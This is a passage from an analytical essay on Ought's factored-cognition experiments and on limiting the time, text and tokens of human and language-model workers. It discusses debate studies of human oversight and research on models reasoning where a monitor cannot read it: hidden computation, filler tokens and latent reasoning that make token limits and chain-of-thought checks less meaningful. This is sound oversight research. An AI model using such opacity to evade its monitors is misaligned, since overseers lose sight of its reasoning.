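Relay's results fit both Shah's explanation, that ten minutes was too short for these problems, and Wentworth's, that people are generally bad at dividing this sort of work. To distinguish between them, Ought would have had to give the same puzzles to comparable teams with turns of, say, 10, 20 and 40 minutes.

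Wentworth's wider argument does not depend on Relay. He points out that a business owner and a lawyer usually write a worse contract together than an owner who knows the law would write alone, and that this has remained true for centuries although fixing it would be profitable. In the discussion that followed, Wei Dai objected that people in real institutions have different interests, which distort what they tell one another, while the copies in HCH would not have different interests. Relay gives Wentworth slight support here, because its players all wanted the puzzle solved and had no obvious reason to mislead anyone, yet still found the handovers very hard. The support is only slight because the players were also strangers of unequal skill, which copies would not be.

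### Ninety seconds per workspace

Mosaic's participants had far less time per turn than Relay's. In late 2018, Ought held seven one-hour online sessions, roughly weekly, each with 7 to 10 people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. Together, the participants spent about 50 hours splitting questions and discussing how to do it better. In six of the sessions, the questions came from the SAT, an American college-admissions test whose reading section asks candidates about passages they have read. In every session but the last, participants had a time limit, generally 90 seconds per workspace.

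Someone who reads an 850-word film review in four minutes reads about 320 words in 90 seconds, which is less than a typical SAT passage. No one could just read the passage and answer, and Ought confirms that the time budgets forced people to divide the work.

A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least 1 to 2 hours when divided among several people, or about twelve times as long. Ought does not specify whether these hours are elapsed time or the combined labour of all participants. If they are elapsed time, the total labour was greater still, because several people were working at once. The groups solved only a few of the questions they attempted in their one-hour sessions. Ought thought they could have solved many or all of them with more total time, and planned to let fully informed participants answer some of the subquestions directly.

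Compared with Relay, the sessions had the advantage of a fairly stable group that could learn from week to week. In Ought's earlier internal trials, users were supposed to hold back voluntarily, for instance by not using all their time. Ought had since dropped this expectation and let participants do anything the software allowed. This makes an experiment simpler to take part in, and the results no longer depend on how scrupulously each person follows an unwritten rule.

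Ought summed up one lesson as "limit bandwidth, not time". The time limit made people split the questions, but it also made them frantic, which may have made the problem harder than necessary. A worker has 90 seconds to read a question, decide how to divide it and phrase a subquestion that a stranger can understand. If the subquestion is badly phrased, the next worker loses time on it, and the tree may fail because everyone was in a hurry, even if the question divides well. Ought became more optimistic about limiting each workspace to something like 400 characters of input and output, which prevents any one worker from seeing the whole passage but lets people think at their own pace.

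The lesson sounds right for reading comprehension, where the clock was meant to stop people from taking in the whole text. But it rests on participants' impressions from a handful of sessions, and Ought reported no comparison of time limits and character limits on the same questions. Without a clock, a person may also spend an hour thinking about 400 characters, so a character limit alone doesn't produce the short contributions that Ought wanted to collect as training data.

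Trees could still grow large after the time limit was removed. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes the next series of experiments, in which judges could read at most 650 characters and ask at most six questions before choosing between two experts' answers. One tree, which Ought calls an extreme example, ran for over two months without producing an answer to the top-level question. It contained 42 subquestions, and 22 people had worked on 195 assignments. Even if each assignment took fifteen minutes, the work would total only about 49 hours, so much of the two months was probably spent waiting for someone to take the next assignment. A time limit on each node would have capped the hours of work but would not have prevented that delay.

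Ought said that splitting questions in this way had seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that the Mosaic participants could learn to solve SAT questions reliably with more practice and more time per question, but it suspected that the sessions had not yet reached the difficult part of the problem.

### What a clock leaves uncontrolled

Workers given the same amount of time can take in different amounts of information. In ten minutes, someone who reads 150 words a minute covers 1,500 words and someone who reads 300 covers 3,000, so a time limit meant to restrict what workers know about the larger task gives the faster reader twice as much context. Skill also affects how much workers can do in the time. A strong programmer may finish in one turn what a weaker one could not do in a day, so in a chain that mixes the two, the same limit allows very different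 amounts of work depending on whose turn it is.

A time limit can also change people's idea of how large a task is. Goswami and Urminsky tested this with their jigsaw. They randomly assigned 116 people to do the same puzzle with a five-minute limit, a fifteen-minute limit or no limit, paid them a flat fee of $3, and let them leave as soon as they had finished. Another 602 people took part online as judges, and some of them had to predict how long an average worker would take under one of the limits. The judges knew that the limits were random and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

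| Limit on the worker | Average time taken (minutes) | Average time predicted (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.24 | 3.49 |
| 15 minutes | 2.75 | 6.89 |
| None | 2.23 | – |

The differences between the workers' times were not statistically significant, but the judges' predictions nearly doubled when the limit rose from five to fifteen minutes. Goswami and Urminsky attribute this to an overlearned association. Big tasks usually come with long deadlines, so people infer a big task from a long deadline, even when they know the deadline was set at random. In their other studies, the effect persisted when the worker did not know about the limit, and it also appeared among experienced managers.

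Workers who split a task have to make this kind of estimate, because they must judge whether a stranger can answer each subquestion in the time allowed. If a fifteen-minute limit makes every piece look larger than a five-minute limit does, workers may divide the same question differently for no good reason. This is an extrapolation, since the judges in the study estimated how long a jigsaw would take and did not divide anything.

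The workers' own times are weak evidence that people do not stretch their work to fill a generous limit. But every worker finished inside the limit, so the study did not test limits that bind, and Goswami and Urminsky cite older laboratory experiments in which people did take longer when they were allowed to. Relay's turns averaged ten minutes, and the players may have needed all the time they had or may have carried on because there was time left.

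### Judges in studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments on human oversight have mostly moved away from short deadlines for the human judge. They limit the length or number of exchanges instead, and the judge's time depends on those limits.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about the disease. In some sessions, two AI debaters argued for opposite answers. In others, a single AI consultant argued for one answer, which was right about half the time. Each session had three rounds, in which the judge could question the AI, and tasks averaged about 11 minutes. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy.

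The 11 minutes are an average that Rahman and colleagues measured, while Relay's ten minutes were a cut-off. A ten-minute cut-off would probably have interrupted many of their sessions before the final judgement. Their figure also includes the time judges spent writing questions to the AI and, at the end, a justification of their verdict.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) gives each debater three turns and limits each turn to 100 words to hold the judge's attention. A whole debate is therefore at most 600 words, which takes about three minutes to read at the pace of the film-review example. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, but there was no comparable gain when they heard from a single consultant.

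Each participant in that experiment judged only one debate, so no one could use anything learned in an earlier one. Many of Rahman and colleagues' judges completed several sessions, and many of Relay's players took several turns. Repetition gives people practice, but a limit on each session doesn't limit their use of what they learned in earlier ones.

| Experiment | What the rules limit | Time per person |
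|---|---|---|
| Relay | Minutes per turn | 10 minutes, then a cut-off |
| Mosaic, first six sessions | Seconds per workspace | Generally 90 seconds |
| Rahman and colleagues | Rounds of exchange | About 11 minutes per task, measured |
| Carro and colleagues | Words per debating turn | About 3 minutes to read a full debate, estimated |

The accuracy figures in the two debate studies don't show whether more time helps a judge, because the studies also used different claims and different AI systems, and only Rahman and colleagues' judges could question the debaters. To find out, researchers would have to vary the time and keep everything else the same.

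In their theoretical work, Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure human oversight by counting the judge's queries to the debate transcript, because they consider human time among the most expensive resources in practice. Converting this count into time requires measuring how long a query takes. The 23 or so queries for a circuit with a million gates would take less than four minutes at ten seconds each, but more than four hours if each took as long as one of Rahman and colleagues' sessions.

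## Limiting what a worker can read, write and keep

A limit on text lets people think for as long as they like, but restricts how much of the larger task they can know. Ought came to prefer such a limit for Mosaic after the 90-second sessions made participants frantic. The first version of Mosaic, released by July 2018, let users build question trees and pass pointers, but did not limit text (Ought, 2018). By December the programmer Zak Miller had added a cap on the characters entering and leaving each workspace, and Ought suggested setting it at about 400.

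At the reading pace in the film-review example, a person takes about 19 seconds to read 400 characters, or roughly 68 words. In 90 seconds they could read nearly 1,900 characters, but would have no time left to think or write. The 400-character limit therefore allows about a fifth as much text as the 90-second limit, and a worker under both would still have over a minute to think or write.

### What counts toward 400 characters

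Ought suggested that each workspace could "read/write at most 400 characters of input/output". This could mean 400 characters in each direction or 400 altogether. Suppose a worker receives a 120-character question, asks two subquestions of 80 characters each, gets two answers of 100 each, and replies in 100. The worker has then received 320 characters and sent 260. The worker may also open a pointer to a 150-character quotation.

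| Rule | Characters counted | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 400 in and 400 out | 320 in, 260 out | Yes |
| 400 in and out together | 580 | No |
| 400 in and 400 out, opened quotation counts | 470 in, 260 out | No |
| 400 in and 400 out, opened quotation is free | 320 in, 260 out | Yes, though the worker has read 470 |

Text behind a pointer has to count when a worker opens it, or the worker could read the whole passage despite the limit. Mosaic automatically turned any text in square brackets in a worker's output into a pointer. If only visible characters counted, a worker could put an entire page in brackets and send it as a label of two or three characters. This does no harm as long as opening the page counts against the next worker's allowance.

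Returned answers are harder to budget for because nobody knows in advance how long another person's answer will be. An experimenter can cap the length of each answer separately or keep answers closed until the worker opens them. Ought's *Patchwork*, a command-line program that Ben Weinstein-Raun wrote to work out the foundations for Mosaic's next version, keeps them closed. Its user sees the question, a scratchpad and any subquestions already asked, but has to enter a command to open an answer.

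Notes matter mainly when one worker takes over from another. A worker's notes contain nothing new to that worker, but they give a successor more text to read. Suppose each new worker gets a fresh allowance and notes don't count against it. One worker can then copy 400 characters of a 5,000-character review into the notes, the next can add another 400, and the thirteenth will have the whole review in view.

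### Text in view and text in total

A context limit, which caps the text in view at once, is weaker than a bandwidth limit of the same size, which caps all the text that passes through a node. For example, a screen might show 400 characters of a review, with arrows to the next and previous parts. Ought treats such arrows as a kind of pointer. A reader can click through thirteen screens and read the whole review with no more than 400 characters in view at any time. A bandwidth limit of 400 characters would stop the same reader after one screen.

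A context limit is still useful if a different person handles each screen. Each decision then depends on at most 400 task-specific characters, and someone who checks it later can see exactly what the worker saw. If one person handles all thirteen screens, the limit makes reading awkward but doesn't stop them from understanding the whole.

The 2019 experiments limited the total text a judge could read to 650 characters. Two experts who had read an entire album review each gave the judge an answer to a question about it, such as what the reviewer thought of the album. One expert was honest and the other tried to trick the judge into choosing a wrong answer. Neither could lie about a quotation or its position in the text. Each of the judge's follow-up questions went to a new judge, who chose between two rival answers in the same way.

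If returned answers count toward that experiment's 650-character limit, the answers to all six permitted questions can average at most 108 characters each, and fewer once the judge has read the question and the two original answers. Judges with so little text needed help with planning as well as with facts. Paul Christiano and William Saunders, who worked on Ought's experiments, proposed that judges always ask the experts how to compare the answers, and then follow that procedure. Ought thought this and several other strategies were promising, but that none was sufficient alone. By October 2019 it had not shown that judges could reliably find the honest answer.

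### Using data without reading it

Pointers let workers with tight limits handle large objects. Ought introduces them with the example of multiplying 351 by 5019. To delegate part of this, a worker can write "What is [300] × [5019]?", and the brackets turn both numbers into pointers. The next worker sees something like "What is #1 × #2?" and can open a pointer to see the number or pass it along unread in a further subquestion.

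With such short numbers this gains nothing, but the same method works for numbers too long for anybody to read. Suppose that each number consists of a pointer to its last digit and a pointer to all the digits before it. Schoolbook multiplication then goes as follows:

1. The worker opens #1 and reads "the number whose last digit is #3 and whose other digits are #4".
2. The worker asks two subquestions, "What is #4 × #2?" and "What is #3 × #2?", and receives the closed answers #5 and #6.
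3. The worker asks "What is #5 with a zero on the end, plus #6?" and sends back a pointer to the result.

The procedure relies on the rule that (10a + b) × m = 10 × (a × m) + b × m, where a is #4, b is #3 and m is #2. The worker who receives #4 × #2 repeats the procedure with one digit fewer. Once a single digit is left, a worker opens it and multiplies the other number by it one digit at a time. Each of these workspaces needs fewer than 200 characters however long the numbers are, and nobody learns what the numbers were. The procedure needs many workers, because multiplying two numbers of a million digits each requires a trillion single-digit products.

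Pointers also make the order of work more flexible. In *Patchwork*, a worker can put a pointer to one question's answer in the next question before anyone has written that answer. If the worker opens the pointer before then, the workspace pauses until the answer exists.

Ought applies the same idea to a book, stored as a *linked list*, in which each item holds a little text and a pointer to the next item. The first worker sees the first few sentences and a pointer to the rest. This worker can summarise the book by asking for a summary of the rest and combining it with the content of those sentences. At 300 characters per item, a book of 500,000 characters has about 1,670 items, so the summary passes through about 1,670 people in turn. If workers instead keep splitting the book in half, the longest chain has only about 11 handovers.

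Books are also harder than multiplication because nobody has a rule for deciding which sentences matter. One of Ought's sample tasks is to read a book and explain why a character did something. The reason may be a remark in the opening chapter that looks trivial to anyone who doesn't know how the story ends. A worker who sees 300 characters of text from that chapter has to decide whether to report the remark, and the worker who could recognise its importance may never hear of it. Pointers let the second worker ask for the remark, but only if they already suspect it exists.

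In *meta-execution*, an idea that Ought takes from Christiano, workers may not see whole words of the text they are working on. A worker receives "The question that starts with word #2 and continues with words #3", and someone who opens #2 finds a pointer to its first letter and another to the remaining letters. One purpose is to let many people examine, in harmless pieces, a text that would cause a person who read it to malfunction, perhaps because it is manipulative. But people who receive a sentence letter by letter can hardly use their ability to understand language, which is much of what they would otherwise contribute.

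Another purpose is to make steps reusable. If a worker chose a step without opening a pointer, a program can repeat that step for any data behind the pointer. Derek Elkins tested this with Affable, a prototype he wrote for Ought, on the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language. According to Ought, after people worked through two short expressions by asking and answering questions, the program could evaluate every later expression without human help, including some that loop forever. Elkins confirmed the result by reading the stored steps as code. The test shows that short steps can carry out an algorithm, but since Elkins knew in advance which procedure he wanted, it didn't test whether short steps can find one.

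Unread data can also be wrong. If a subquestion fails and the worker passes on its answer unopened, somebody further along may receive "What is 7 * [I can't answer that question]?", an example from Ought's description of *Patchwork*. The description suggests preparing two next steps, one for success and one for failure. An explicit failure is easy to notice once someone opens the pointer, but a wrong number looks like any other number.

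### What the next worker inherits

How much of a worker's written work reaches a successor depends on the design of the workspace, and Ought considers several.

| Workspace | What the next worker finds | What the next worker lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Append-only list | Every action so far and its result | Only unwritten thoughts |
| Editable registers | The current content of each numbered or lettered slot | Overwritten results and the reasons for replacing them |
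| Free text | The latest version of the notes | Deleted passages, unless the software keeps old versions |
| Persistent workspace | A finished answer with its notes and subquestions, all open to revision | Depends on which of the other formats it uses |

An append-only workspace preserves the most information but soon exceeds a limit on how much text a worker can read. If each subquestion takes 80 characters and each answer 100, three subquestions and their answers take 540, and a worker with a limit of 400 can't read them all. The worker could leave old answers closed, but would then have to guess from the subquestions which ones to open.

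Registers keep the page short because a worker can send out a new subquestion and direct its answer to register A, where it replaces the old content. The next worker can't tell whether the number in A is a first guess or the product of three corrections, while a person who had worked throughout would remember what A used to contain. Ought notes that such edits widen the gap between one person who works throughout and a series of people who take turns.

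Free text is the most natural format for people, and Relay's players used it in their shared documents. It needs an extra rule for where the answers to subquestions go and what happens to them when someone rewrites the surrounding notes. It also doesn't limit the length of the notes, and one Relay player inherited ten pages of them.

*Patchwork* combines several of these designs. It keeps subquestions in a growing list, lets the worker replace the scratchpad, and includes a link to the previous version of the workspace. A later worker can recover an old note by following these links back. However, the program keeps no recoverable record of which pointers a worker opened, so a later worker may not know whether an earlier decision was based on the full text or on a guess.

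A persistent workspace stays open, whereas in the other designs a reply ends the work at a node and any mistake in it remains. The workspace starts with an empty answer, and each new worker makes one small improvement or passes. When someone changes the answer, the program marks the workspace above as stale, meaning that another worker should review it. When someone rewords the questions for the workspaces below, the program marks those as stale too. No single worker therefore has to get a node entirely right. Ought considers that requirement a serious burden in the other designs, where one bad reply can spoil everything above it.

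A persistent node never closes and can receive visits forever, so any lifetime cap on the text passing through it will eventually run out. The experimenter has to limit the text in each visit instead and decide separately how many visits a node may have. Ought's best guess is to start each node with a small budget and raise it later if more work on the node seems worthwhile. A program also has to choose which workspace comes next, because no worker sees more than one.

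### What 200 characters of evidence could do

The film-review experiment is Ought's most thorough test of a text limit. Ought built 51 trees about 51 reviews and collected 2,722 judgments. Each tree came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the main claim. At depth 1, they also saw up to 200 characters of quotations supporting the claim and up to 200 against it. At depth 2, subclaims stood between the main claim and the quotations, and each judge saw only one step. Judges of the step from the subclaims to the main claim saw up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of rebuttals.

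| Version | Steps per tree, on average | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 | 1 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Depth 1 | 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Depth 2 | 4.2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures use Ought's after-the-fact cut-offs, and the last row covers only the 49 trees that had at least four judgments for every step.

A tree of depth 1 has a single step, so every judge sees the complete argument. Ten of the fourteen percentage points gained over the bare claim are already present at this depth, which shows that a few well-chosen quotations help people who haven't read a review. Only the last four points could come from splitting the argument among several judges, and some of those judges also had more text. Ought says that its results don't show whether the two depths differ significantly.

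Accuracy at depth 2 also depended on the most sceptical judge of each step. In the setting above, a step passed if the 1st percentile of its ratings was over 23%. Steps had seven or eight ratings on average, so the 1st percentile was practically the lowest rating. Averaging the ratings would have worked worse, because the judges disagreed widely and tended to believe what they read. The mean rating for most steps was above 50%, even for claims the experts knew to be false.

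To study the mistakes, Ought used a more lenient rule, which required a 25th-percentile rating above 50% at every step. Under this rule, nine false claims passed and twelve true ones failed. In eight of the nine false claims, judges failed to notice that evidence for part of the claim was missing, and in eight the individual steps were too complex. Half of the true claims that failed rested on evidence too ambiguous or indirect for a small tree. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to eight of the twelve failures.

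The text limit was imperfect because many judges rated more than one step of the same tree, and some may have known more than their screen showed. Ought assigned people to different trees where it could, asked them whether they had relied on earlier steps, and dropped the judgments of those who had. The claims also favoured the method, since Ought's staff wrote them and had instructions to choose claims that a tree of depth 2 would support well.

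Ought concluded that judges with little context can distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones, but that the method was brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. It expected larger trees and more varied kinds of evidence to improve the results. Over time, it wanted to show that a tree of depth 5 can reliably settle more claims than one of depth 2, and that the method also works for claims about whole collections of books. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, announced the results on the LessWrong forum in January 2020. A commenter who could find no later update wrote that the experiments did not seem very conclusive and asked what had happened to the further ones Ought had planned. In the next posts on its website, Ought announced $3.8 million in donations, a new focus on forecasting, and then Elicit, an AI research assistant.

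I think the cautious half of Ought's conclusion is the better supported one.

### Caveats that do not fit

The film experiment also shows that a true statement can mislead when a limit cuts it short. In some trees, a 300-character quotation would have corrected a false impression that a 200-character one could not. In others, such as the one with the claim about high-school activists, no single quotation of reasonable length contained the correction.

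Tone is especially hard to quote. One review describes a nursing-home worker named Ruth, who puts up with a racist patient, a traffic jam and a stranger who spoils the plot of her novel. No single sentence gives much indication of whether the film is good, but the paragraph as a whole is favourable. A worker who has read it could report "the reviewer likes the film" in 27 characters, but a judge who may accept only quotations could not confirm that report.

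Other failures came from restrictions on the kind of text workers could write, so a higher character limit would not have prevented them. In one case, an expert claimed that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. One subclaim was that the reviewer was excited that the film was spreading, and the others were about its politics. Together the subclaims look convincing, but the film's artistic treatment of history was what had pleased the reviewer. The expert who wrote the rebuttals could use only quotations, and so could not point out that evidence was missing. Ought therefore proposed letting rebuttals include explanations, but had not tried this.

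The claim about the Chinese film was deliberately false, but workers who paraphrase one another could produce the same error by accident. One might report that the reviewer is glad the film is spreading. The next, who has been asked about politics, might write that the reviewer is glad the film's message is spreading. Each change is small, and each worker sees only the latest wording. If a caveat has a 95% chance of surviving each handover, independently of the others, it has a 57% chance of surviving the 11 handovers in the halved book and practically no chance of surviving 1,670. Ought's advice to make each step simpler would help the judges, but it would also make the trees larger and add handovers.

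Tight limits may also tempt people to abbreviate. "Rev +ve on film, neg on pol" also takes 27 characters and saves the writer a sentence, but a stranger may read "pol" as "police" or not understand it at all. A stable team like Mosaic's would probably develop its own shorthand over several weeks. This would prevent misunderstandings within the team, but it would also fit more information into 400 characters than the experimenter intended, and an outsider checking the work would need a key. A manual with definitions and worked examples gives everyone the same key from the start, though someone has to anticipate which words will be misunderstood.

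Workers can also recover lost context if the software lets them see workspaces higher in the tree. Ought gives the example of a worker who doesn't know which unit of measurement would be most useful in an answer. Instead of asking the person who posed the question, the worker can create a subquestion about what the answer is for, with access to the workspaces above. The node is then less self-contained than the Factored Cognition Hypothesis requires, and anything a worker opens uses up part of the allowance.

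Another remedy, which uses fewer characters, is to attach the caveat as a pointer. "Yes, but see #4" is 15 characters long, and the explanation behind #4 can be as long as necessary. The next worker still has to decide, from the word "but" alone, whether to use 200 characters to open it.

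## Setting the limits when the worker is a language model

Some of the problems with human workers disappear when the worker is a language model. A model does no thinking while it waits for an answer, so nobody needs to pause its timer, and each new call starts with no memory of earlier ones unless the experimenter supplies it. But a model's training data may have included the text that the experimenter withholds. With tools and enough tokens, a model may also finish a job by itself that takes a skilled person hours.

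### Six controls and their loopholes

A *call* sends a model some text, the *prompt*, and returns the text that the model generates. Reasoning models generate their working, which many services hide, before the answer. A model with tools can also generate a request to search the web or run code. The program that called the model carries out the request and calls the model again with the result, so one worker may consist of many calls in a loop.

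| Control | How the program enforces it | Can the model overrun it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt length | Rejects or cuts the text before sending it | No, but a cut may remove the sentence that matters |
| Visible answer | Stops after a set number of tokens | No, but the answer may break off in the middle |
| Hidden reasoning | A hard stop, an effort setting or an instruction in the prompt | Not past a hard stop, but easily past an instruction |
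| Tool calls | Refuses requests after the nth | No, but a single request can start a great deal of work |
| Turns | Ends the loop after the nth call | No, but each turn may bring a fresh output allowance |
| Memory between calls | Decides what goes into the next prompt | Only through a route left open, such as a shared folder |

A model with its hidden reasoning switched off may reason in its visible answer instead. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tried to make 13 models answer immediately by disabling the reasoning setting and starting each reply with "Answer:". Under some conditions, one model, Qwen3.5-397B, still produced long outputs. An experimenter who limits reasoning therefore has to cap the length of the visible answer as well.

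An effort setting, such as "low" or "high", selects a way of working that the developer trained into the model, not a fixed number of tokens. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a review of methods that use more computation to answer a question, describes a simple case in which LG trained its EXAONE-4.0 models jointly to respond with and without explicit reasoning. Switching between these modes changes how much a model usually writes, but a hard question may still produce a long answer.

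A cap on tool calls limits the number of requests but not the work each one starts. With one request, a worker could solve many of Relay's Project Euler puzzles by running a short program that tests a billion candidates. The experimenter therefore also has to limit how long the code runs and how much text it returns, and block network access if the code could fetch a published solution. In recursive language models, where a worker's code can call further models, even a strict limit on one call does not limit the total work.

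Text is harder to count when a conversation has several turns, because the program resends the whole conversation each time. If the first prompt has 1,000 tokens and each later turn adds 1,000, the model processes 55,000 input tokens over ten turns, although the conversation contains only 10,000. The 55,000 figure measures computation. A bandwidth limit should use the 10,000 figure, because rereading a sentence gives the worker no new information about the task.

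A model call matches the memory limits of Ought's idealised worker more closely than Mosaic's participants did. Any information carried over between calls comes from the surrounding software, for instance when someone leaves a memory feature on.

### Stopping the reasoning

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of controlling how long a model reasons. They trained a model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 worked questions, then controlled the length of its reasoning by *budget forcing*. When the reasoning reaches the limit, the program inserts the marker that ends the reasoning stage, and the model has to give its best current answer. The program can also impose a minimum by suppressing the marker and adding the word "Wait" if the model ends its reasoning too soon. In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry", then rechecked the word after the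 added "Wait" and found three.

The alternatives were to put instructions in the prompt or to generate answers repeatedly until one was short enough. Muennighoff and colleagues tried all the methods on the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition.

| Method | Runs within the limit | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Budget forcing | 100% | 56.7% |
| Prompt states a maximum number of tokens | 40% | 40.0% |
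| Prompt states a maximum number of steps | 60% | 36.7% |
| Prompt asks for short or long thinking | 50% | 36.7% |
| Repeated attempts until one is short enough | 100% | 40.0% |

These percentages are coarse because most rows come from five runs and the fourth from only two. With five runs, 40% control means two runs. Some limits failed because the model couldn't reliably count its own tokens, even after training for it. When the prompt limited the number of steps, each meant to be about 100 tokens long, the model wrote either a few long steps or many short ones, and the total number of tokens hardly changed. Telling the model its token limit and enforcing it by budget forcing gave full control, but the best score stayed at 40%.

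Repeating a task until an answer fits the token limit skews the results. Muennighoff and colleagues needed an average of 655 tries to get each answer under 3,500 tokens, and accuracy was higher under tight limits than under loose ones. They suspect that short answers tend to come from runs in which the model was on the right track from the start, while long ones contain mistakes and backtracking. An experimenter who discards every worker that overruns would therefore select lucky attempts, and the tree's results would overstate how capable its workers are.

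Budget forcing adds another rule for what happens when time runs out. The program makes the model return an answer, which may be a guess, instead of discarding unfinished work or passing it on as it stands. The worker above can't tell such an answer from a finished one unless the program labels it. The minimum would settle a question that Mosaic's participants left open, whether a worker should spend leftover time. In *s1* the extra thinking raised the score from 50% to 57%, or from 15 problems to 17. The gains had levelled off by the sixth time the program kept the model from stopping, and doing this too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

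Later work has kept the method. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, the follow-up s1.1 models combine it with parallel attempts and a majority vote. *UniT* (2026) applies it to a model that makes and edits pictures. It counts rounds of image generation instead of tokens, because those rounds take most of the time. If the model makes more images than the budget allows, UniT uses the last one within the budget and ignores the rest. This limits what counts toward the result, but the model still does the extra work. A decomposition experiment can also ignore rounds beyond the budget, as long as nothing from them reaches another worker.

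Softer budgets give mixed results. *Plan and Budget* (2025) reports average token use with and without an overall budget. In one comparison, the budget lowered the average from about 3,520 to 2,570 for the reasoning model QwQ-32B and from 711 to 636 for OpenAI's o4-mini. In two others, the average for o4-mini rose slightly, from 535 to 579 and from 347 to 355. Such a budget may reduce average token use, but an experimenter can't rely on it to limit how many tokens a worker uses.

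### What a token count leaves out

A model generates each token in a *forward pass*, one run through all its layers of calculation. The pass performs a huge number of operations at the same time but only a limited number one after another. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure this limit by *opaque serial depth*, the length of the longest chain of operations that a model can carry out between one piece of readable text and the next.

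Brown-Cohen and colleagues count a model's depth in steps, with each operation combining at most two numbers. Adding eight numbers therefore takes three steps (four sums at once, then two, then one), and adding a thousand takes ten. They put the depth of the smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family at no more than 4,490 steps per token and that of the largest at no more than 11,662. By these upper limits, 385 tokens from the large model allow as long a chain of operations as 1,000 from the small one, so the same token cap is looser for the large model even if both use their steps equally well.

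Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rough formula for standard models:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the width of the model's internal representation, S is the number of tokens in view, and the brackets mean rounding up. A model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and 131,072 tokens in view has a depth of about 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the number of tokens adds only 60 steps, so a longer prompt gives the worker more information but lets it take hardly any more consecutive steps of thought.

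Depth per token has grown slowly in models with public designs, and Sheffield and colleagues found no such model that reasons in ordinary text and has a depth above 17,000. For closed models, outsiders depend on company statements. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

Token limits could become much less meaningful if model designs change. In *latent reasoning*, a model feeds its internal state back into itself without turning it into words. A hundred such steps multiply the depth by about a hundred but may add no tokens. Models that store and reread memories in an unreadable form have a similar effect, whereas plain-text summaries and notes do not raise the depth. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports that a model that refines its text over several rounds could have up to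 28.6 times the depth of a comparable Gemma 4 model if the intermediate rounds are unreadable, but only 1.1 times if people can read them.

A model's depth limits how many consecutive steps it can take without writing anything, but it can still do a good deal within that limit. Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-397B ten solved examples and asked it to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers with no written working. It was right 90.6% of the time. Ought's standard example of a question worth splitting, 351 × 5019, is a smaller multiplication, so a limit of zero reasoning tokens would not make it necessary to split the problem between workers when each is such a model.

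Even meaningless tokens can improve a model's accuracy. When Baherwani and colleagues put a fixed string, such as a list of animals or the counting numbers, between the question and the answer, accuracy rose by up to 13 percentage points, though the gain depended heavily on the model, the task and the string. They credit Ryan Greenblatt with showing in 2025 that recent frontier models can benefit from such filler without special training, even when it only repeats the question.

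Experiments have only partly established that filler gives the model extra thinking time. In one multiplication test, the gain remained when the filler positions had no access to the question, so the model cannot have been working on the question there. The filler may sometimes just change how the model responds. Whatever the explanation, an experimenter who compares workers should keep padding and repeated instructions the same for all of them.

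A short prompt also doesn't stop a model from using what it learned in training. Roger Ebert's reviews are widely available online, so a model that sees only a claim about one of his reviews may remember the text that Ought withheld from its judges. A model may also remember published solutions to Project Euler puzzles. Ought's bare-claim test, in which people did no better than chance, is a useful check for models too. If a model scores well above chance on the bare claims, the character limit isn't keeping the review from it. Using material written after the model's training avoids much of the problem.

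### How much one unrestricted worker can do

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the research organisation METR updates as it tests new systems, compares AI models with skilled people. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt tasks and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs AI models on the same tasks and, for each model, fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. A model's *50% time horizon* is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

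GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites METR data giving Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, a horizon of about 12 hours, corrected down from about 14.5. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

Ought estimated that one person would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve a typical Relay puzzle. That is within all these horizons, and the puzzles are similar to METR's software tasks. Several 2026 models could probably solve many of them alone if they had tools and no tight budget. A relay of such models could then succeed even if the handovers didn't help, so an experimenter who wants a "ten-minute" worker has to limit what the model can do.

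To measure a model's time horizon, METR runs the model in a loop with tools and lets it take many steps, rather than a single exchange, up to a limit on tokens and time. It then checks that the token budget was sufficient, because a tight budget would make the model look less capable than it is. A decomposition experiment instead needs a budget tight enough to restrict what the worker can do.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, not how long the model works on it. METR finds that AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go. In ten minutes, a model might therefore do work that would take a person half an hour or an hour, depending on the model, the task and the speed of the service that runs the model.

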